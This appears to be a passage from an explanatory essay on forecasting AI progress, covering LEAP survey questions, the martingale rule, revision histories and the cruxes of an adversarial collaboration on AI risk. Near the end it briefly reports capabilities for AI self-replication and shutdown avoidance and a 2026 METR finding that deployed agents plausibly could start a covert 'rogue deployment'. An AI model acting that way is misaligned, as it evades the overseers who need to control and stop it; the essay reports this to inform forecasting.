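But probably few people worked this out during the survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and titotal notes that nothing at the end reminded readers what they had to predict. David Mathers, one of the panel's forecasters, admitted that he thought it asked how likely each scenario was to win the most votes. Some people may have ignored the panel and given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original description was right for them. Correcting the report can't separate these people from those who answered the question as written.

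### The organisers' defence and a proposed replacement

The Institute asked about the panel instead of about AI because anyone can count the panel's votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, in which case nobody could score a direct forecast.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that the question helps separate an individual's quirks from the group's opinion. He imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's own verdict contains no information about AI, but he can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say, and the Institute can reward him if he is right.

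A single question can't do this reliably, as titotal replied. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel will recognise it, or may think the panel will choose at random. Bob's prediction is also useful only if he knows his colleagues better than the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament knew theirs.

Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it. titotal accepts this but points out that only a few of the 18 questions covered AI progress in general. The affected question came closest to asking whether AI would transform the world by 2030, so readers were especially likely to quote it.

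As a replacement, titotal suggests asking each person:

- how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress are;
- how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice;
- what share of the panel would choose the right scenario if progress really were slow, moderate or rapid.

The expert in the example would answer 23% for rapid progress on the first question and 90% on the last. Readers could then see what she believes about AI and how much she trusts the panel. The Institute could score the second question as soon as it had counted the votes. The last question would be harder to score than titotal implies, because someone would have to decide which scenario had happened. The Institute could ask each forecaster to decide in 2030, but a forecaster could then protect her score by changing her verdict.

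More questions also make the survey longer. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, says the team tested a version with a section on current AI capabilities, but that longer surveys can make people's answers worse. The direct question seems worth the extra minute because it is the one most readers want answered, even though nobody can score it.

Neither version addresses Bouchard's other main criticism, that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. That scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected AI to stagnate still had to choose it as the best match, and the label "slow" may have led others to expect more. Murphy replied that some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. If people who read the same description disagree this much about the present, they will probably disagree in 2030 too, and the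 votes will partly measure how they read the scenarios.

### A majority vote on AGI

The spring 2026 question was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The outcome is either yes or no, so the answer is an ordinary probability, which avoids the confusion over the 23%.

As reported earlier, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will eventually agree, with a median year of 2050 if it does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Both dates assume that the panel agrees. The Institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI, which leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the experts' figures gives the following estimates, which are rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people.

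| Year | Chance of agreement by then, if it ever happens | Overall chance of agreement by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date in the heading.

Even 2057 is a forecast of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when a particular expert thinks it will arrive. A majority forms when the middle member is convinced. Suppose everyone knows that the most easily convinced members will accept in 2035 that AGI exists, the middle member in 2045 and the strictest in 2060. Then everyone should forecast 2045, including the strictest members, who think the majority will be 15 years too early.

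The definition leaves a lot to each member's judgement. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one disputed occupation could be enough for a "no". The Institute's post also gives two different standards. The main text uses the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote requires AI to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of tasks.

Small differences in how members interpret a question affect a majority vote more than the share of votes. If 300 members judge a new AI system independently and each has a 45% chance of calling it AGI, the chance of a majority is about 4%. If each has a 55% chance, the chance of a majority is about 95%. Real members read the same news and influence each other, so the change would be less abrupt, but a slightly stricter panel could still declare AGI years later.

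The possibility of a mistaken vote affects the early dates most. Suppose forecasters think the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong by any given date, whether or not AGI exists. An 80% chance of agreement by 2100 would then imply an only slightly higher chance of AGI by that date, 87.5%. But a 20% chance of agreement by 2039 would imply only a 12.5% chance of AGI by then.

The panel may also not exist when it is due to vote. Murphy and colleagues promise at least three years of surveys from 2025. The experts in the first survey were 37 years old on average, so they would be about 62 in 2050 and 112 in 2100. Forecasters answering for the later dates therefore have to predict the opinions of experts who have not been chosen yet.

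## Whether forecasts about AI move in a predictable direction

A LEAP member who predicts how the panel will vote in 2030 could also ask what she herself will think in 2030. If she expects her estimate to be higher by then, on average, she should raise it now to satisfy the martingale rule. She can do this without new evidence about AI, but it will improve her forecasts only if people who forecast AI tend to revise in a direction they could have predicted.

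### Revising now instead of later

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that many people, including himself, become much more worried that AI will cause a catastrophe after they try a newly released, better model. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But someone who already expected models to improve this fast has learned little from the release, and should have been just as worried beforehand.

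His example uses GPT-6, which was then a model of the future. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If asked today, she may say 10% because nothing around her feels dangerous yet. Or she might work through the two cases but guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% overall. The 18% is a correct average of her numbers, but the 20% is a mistake. She will raise it to 50% when she sees the model, even though she had already assumed the model would be scary.

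Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. On reflection, he expected that he would be much more worried than that if he saw machines that beat humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his estimate. A single doubling is weak evidence of the mistake, since a coherent forecaster can have up to a 50% chance of it, but Carlsmith could also identify the 8% as the number he had got wrong.

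The argument is strongest against very low estimates. Someone may put the risk below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the case for it. If she sees a 10% chance that one will in the next few years, and such a paper would raise her estimate to 1% or more, then that possibility alone means her estimate today should be at least 0.1%. Carlsmith also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who had given a figure of one in five million. For someone with that estimate, the chance of it ever rising to 0.2% can be at most 1 in 10,000.

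This reasoning assumes that the forecaster's later self will judge better. A person who is afraid of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump when she boards the plane, but she shouldn't raise it now. Carlsmith trusts his later self on AI because it will have more data, and because he thinks some dangers are hard to grasp until they are close. A sceptic could reply that a frightening AI system may distort people's judgement, just as boarding the plane distorts hers. The martingale rule can't resolve this disagreement, since it applies only to revisions the forecaster would endorse.

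A forecast that will probably rise is not necessarily too low today. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign telling you so one mile ahead. Your risk of death is 8% now, and there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe could expect to grow more worried in the same way as AGI approaches. But she should expect to go from 8% to 10%, and a jump to 50% would need further explanation.

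### How often an estimate should move

The total movement of a coherent forecast is limited on average, as Augenblick and Rabin showed, but people disagree about how that movement should look from week to week. Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, imagines an estimate that moves in steps of one percentage point until it reaches 0% or 100%. If the estimate starts at p and each step has size s, the expected number of steps is

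p(1 − p) / s².

Starting from 50%, this is 2,500 steps, or nearly five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. Starting from 20%, it is 1,600 steps. Kwa concluded that the estimate of someone who thinks about AI a lot should move by a point in many weeks.

Another commenter, Lawrence, objected that the average can mislead. An estimate of 1% takes 99 steps on average, but half the time the first step takes it to zero. An estimate that moves ten points at a time also needs far fewer steps, only 25 on average from 50%. And if a catastrophe would come without warning, the estimate should fall by only a fraction of a point in each uneventful week, like the earlier forecasts with deadlines.

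The two later agreed that both kinds of model are possible. Kwa still thought that evidence about AI usually arrives in small, frequent pieces, while Lawrence was unsure how many people can use it. Both advised against aiming for a set number of changes. That seems right, because the formula describes the results of good forecasting but doesn't help produce them.

Expected movement is more useful as a check on people whose estimates change too much. One reader reported that his estimate often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, he should expect about 100 such changes over ten years, or ten a year, but he was making at least 17 a year. For someone at 0.1%, ten changes of one point each use up all the expected movement. Someone who gives an estimate that low but often has days at 2% or 3% is probably reporting the wrong number.

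### The record of revisions

The longest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when there would be a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable. Metaculus has had a question on AGI, strictly defined, since 2020. Ajeya Cotra published a well-known report on AI timelines in 2020 and a revised date in 2022.

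In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked LEAP members in summer 2025. The question uses statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Members gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040, and the table shows the average expected level.

| Forecast | First answer | Later answers |
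|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, machines better at every task | 2061 (in 2016) | 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| AI Impacts, every occupation automatable | 2138 (in 2016) | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, strictly defined AGI | mid-century or later (in 2020) | early 2030s (2023) |
| Cotra, transformative AI | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2040 (2022) |
| LEAP experts, level of impact by 2040 | 7.86 (in 2025) | 8.06 (2026) |
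| LEAP superforecasters, same question | 7.50 (in 2025) | 7.89 (2026) |
| LEAP public sample, same question | 7.18 (in 2025) | 7.25 (2026) |

Most of these forecasts moved towards faster progress or a larger impact, but not steadily. The first AI Impacts date hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next year. The second moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier. On Metaculus, much of the change came in 2022 and early 2023. As of June 2026, the site's date for "weakly general" AI was in 2028, within a year or two of its mid-2022 date.

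Some people have moved their dates later, including one of the creators of *AI 2027*. This can happen without any bad news about AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives. Her median date is always about 13 and a half years away, so it moves a year later each year. She can predict this almost perfectly without having made a mistake, because there is also a 5% chance each year that AGI will arrive and bring the date forward by more than a decade. A fall from 2060 to 2047 in one year is therefore more striking than a rise of the same size over 13 years.

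The two AI Impacts questions also show that a date can mean little by itself. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should be automatable, yet in 2023 the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. A small change in how respondents read such a question could move the date more than a year of news about AI does. AI Impacts also surveyed different people each time, 352 in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023.

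LEAP's repeated question avoids most of these problems. The target date stayed at 2040, and the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The expected level is also a mean, which should follow the martingale rule, whereas a median date need not. The forecasts still moved little. About 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than one level and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than one. If each person who moved by more than one level had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five.

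The rise in the averages may still be real, since averages reflect changes too small to appear in those counts. But all 264 people lived through the same nine months of AI news. A shared rise suggests that the news was more impressive than they had expected, and one period isn't enough to tell whether they usually expect too little.

### The Millennium Prize question

Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, gives the figure for 2030 as 20%. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, followed in November 2026.

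The experts expected a solution to take longer than it did. They gave a 20% chance of one by the end of 2030, which, if spread evenly over the period, implies only about a 5% chance by November 2026. Their Brier score on the 2030 question is 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Their 60% forecast for 2040 did better, scoring 0.16.

This was a large surprise rather than a predictable drift. A coherent forecaster who gives an event a 60% probability already expects to move to 100% about 60% of the time. To show that the experts should have revised earlier, one would need evidence that they ignored information available in 2025, or that their forecasts are also too low on many unrelated questions.

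Other forecasters gave similar answers, but to different questions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, based on only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a proof can meet LEAP's criterion months or years before it meets this one. In *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next prize problem to be solved. AI only had to solve it before human mathematicians did, however long that took. A chart of the three answers would show a trend that partly reflects differences in the questions' wording.

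### When a run of revisions shows a mistake

People often take a series of revisions in one direction as proof of bias, reasoning that a fair coin rarely lands the same way five times running. But the revisions of a coherent forecaster need not behave like coin tosses. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow over the next decade, with equal chances, and each year brings a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. If the first five pieces all point to "fast", the forecast goes from 50% to 80%, 94%, 98.5%, 99.6% and 99.9%. The chance of five moves in the same upward direction is

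½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ = 16%,

compared with 3% for a coin. All five revisions come from one fact about the world, which is that progress is fast. If many forecasters see the same evidence, they will all make the same run of revisions, and none of them will have done anything wrong.

Much of the record could reflect a single surprise. Improvements in language models surprised the AI Impacts respondents, the Metaculus crowd, Cotra and the 2022 tournament's forecasters. Counting these as separate failures would make the evidence of bias look much stronger than it is.

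Errors on short-range questions don't all go in the same direction either. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was still too low, but it missed by only two or three problems, which is a smaller error than reaching the 2030 score five years early suggests.

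Forecasters instead overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-engineering problems. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) includes a question, written at the end of 2024, on the best score by the end of 2025. Forecasts were close to 90%, but the best scores were around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch AI found this puzzling, since at least one model could solve 87% of the problems, and advised forecasters not to read much into it. Still, a forecaster who raised every benchmark forecast because of the 2022 tournament would have made this one less accurate.

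### What a test would need

A proper test for predictable drift would use many separate questions about AI and forecasts fixed in advance, so that nobody could select the questions that happened to move. Each question would keep the same wording and end date throughout. The testers would then state a correction, such as "double the odds of every AI milestone", and try it on later questions that weren't used to choose it. If the corrected forecasts had better Brier scores than the originals, forecasters would have a reason to revise now.

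The main difficulty is that questions about AI move together. Suppose probabilities typically change by σ points in a year, and the changes on any two questions have correlation ρ. With n questions, the standard error of the average change is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

If σ is 20 points and forecasters start 5 points too low each year, 64 independent questions would be enough to put that drift two standard errors from zero. If ρ is 0.3, the standard error never falls below 11 points, however many questions the organiser adds. She would instead need about 19 years of forecasts, with a very large set of questions. She would need fewer years if she chose questions with less in common, for instance on chip prices, regulation, robotics and hiring as well as benchmark scores.

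Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI. The nearest equivalent is Augenblick and Rabin's study of geopolitical forecasts. LEAP could eventually provide a test for AI because it surveys the same people each month and has begun to repeat questions. So far it has only one repeat, nine months after the original, and no one has tried a stated correction on the later data. A forecaster who adds a few points to allow for past underestimates may well be right, but she is relying on her own judgement about AI rather than a measured correction.

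### Predicting one's own change of mind

Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked 22 people to do this in April and May 2023. Eleven were "concerned" about AI and eleven were "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on it and the concerned group 31 hours.

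The concerned group and the sceptics argued online and on video calls, and each side learned to summarise the other's case well, but their estimates changed little. The median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. People also hold on to their views in disputes about other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in similar projects described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

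A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This point has some merit, but superforecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two, and it later became clear that they had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had.

The participants then looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates. For each one, they gave the chance that it would happen and their estimate of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the remaining number from the martingale rule. For example, someone at 20% might give a crux a 35% chance and expect to be at 28% if it happened. She must then be at

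(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

if it doesn't. The predictions therefore satisfy the rule by construction, apart from 13 (2% of the total) that the researchers dropped because no sensible number would fit. This makes them useless as evidence that people are coherent, but they still provide something to check later.

The table gives medians for five of the cruxes. Because each median can come from a different person, the figures in each row don't have to average to the group's starting estimate.

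| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned estimate if it happens, if not | Sceptics' estimate if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 21% | 0.20%, 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.00%, 0.10% |
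| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1.00%, 0.02% |

The last two rows are forecasts of other people's forecasts, and each was the most informative crux due by 2030 for the group whose peers it concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants weren't planning to copy their peers. If peers whose reasoning the participants trust had changed their minds, there would probably be evidence that would convince the participants too.

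The groups also disagreed about how the superforecasters' forecasts would change. The median superforecaster was at 0.38% in 2022, and a coherent person with that forecast can give at most a 7.6% chance to ever reaching 5%. The sceptics gave the superforecasters a 5% chance of getting there, which is within the limit. The concerned group gave them a 30% chance, about four times the limit. That is consistent if the group thinks superforecasters have missed something that events will soon reveal, because a forecaster can expect other people's forecasts to be corrected on average, though not her own.

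This also explains why the best crux was expected to produce so little agreement. For a typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the METR question should narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about one point, or 5%. Yael's forecast of 22.9% would rise to 30.5% if METR found the dangerous abilities and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake's would stay near 0.2% either way. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, and at that probability the expected narrowing is zero. The researchers get an expected narrowing only because they combined her probability with Blake's lower one of 15%, which makes it more likely that her forecast will fall toward Blake's.

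### Did they update as predicted?

Some evidence from within the project suggests that forecasters may not anticipate how they will revise their estimates. The concerned group often expected new AI policies to make little difference. Its median would be 20% if governments adopted at least four of 12 listed policy ideas, and 23% if they didn't. Yet during the same two months, three of its members lowered their estimates because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. This doesn't strictly contradict the group's forecasts, because public attention isn't the same as the listed policies, but that member probably hadn't foreseen how she would react.

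The predictions also depended on how long people thought about them. One crux described two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected to be at 37% if this happened. When they spent around an hour on a similar question, the answer was 17%, lower than where they had started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

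Better checks are now possible because some of the events have happened or come close. The mathematics crux included the Riemann hypothesis on its list, but a panel must judge whether AI supplied the key parts of a solution. If the panel decides that it did, participants should barely change their estimates, according to their own predictions. The median sceptic expected a larger change from the forecasting crux, which would double her estimate. AI models had roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, but the crux requires them to outperform superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030.

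The METR crux is harder to interpret. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents deployed inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. That is closer to the crux than a sceptic who gave the crux a 1% chance would have expected by now. But the report did not conclude that AI can gain resources and avoid shutdown in the outside world.

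No one seems to have asked the 22 participants for their current estimates. A follow-up would need careful interpretation, because much else has happened since 2023, and a sceptic who has moved from 0.1% to 1% might have done so for reasons that weren't on the list. The researchers could ask each person how much each event contributed to the change, but the answers would rely on memory. It would be better to collect a new estimate soon after each crux resolves, while little else has changed, and compare it with the number the same person gave in 2023.
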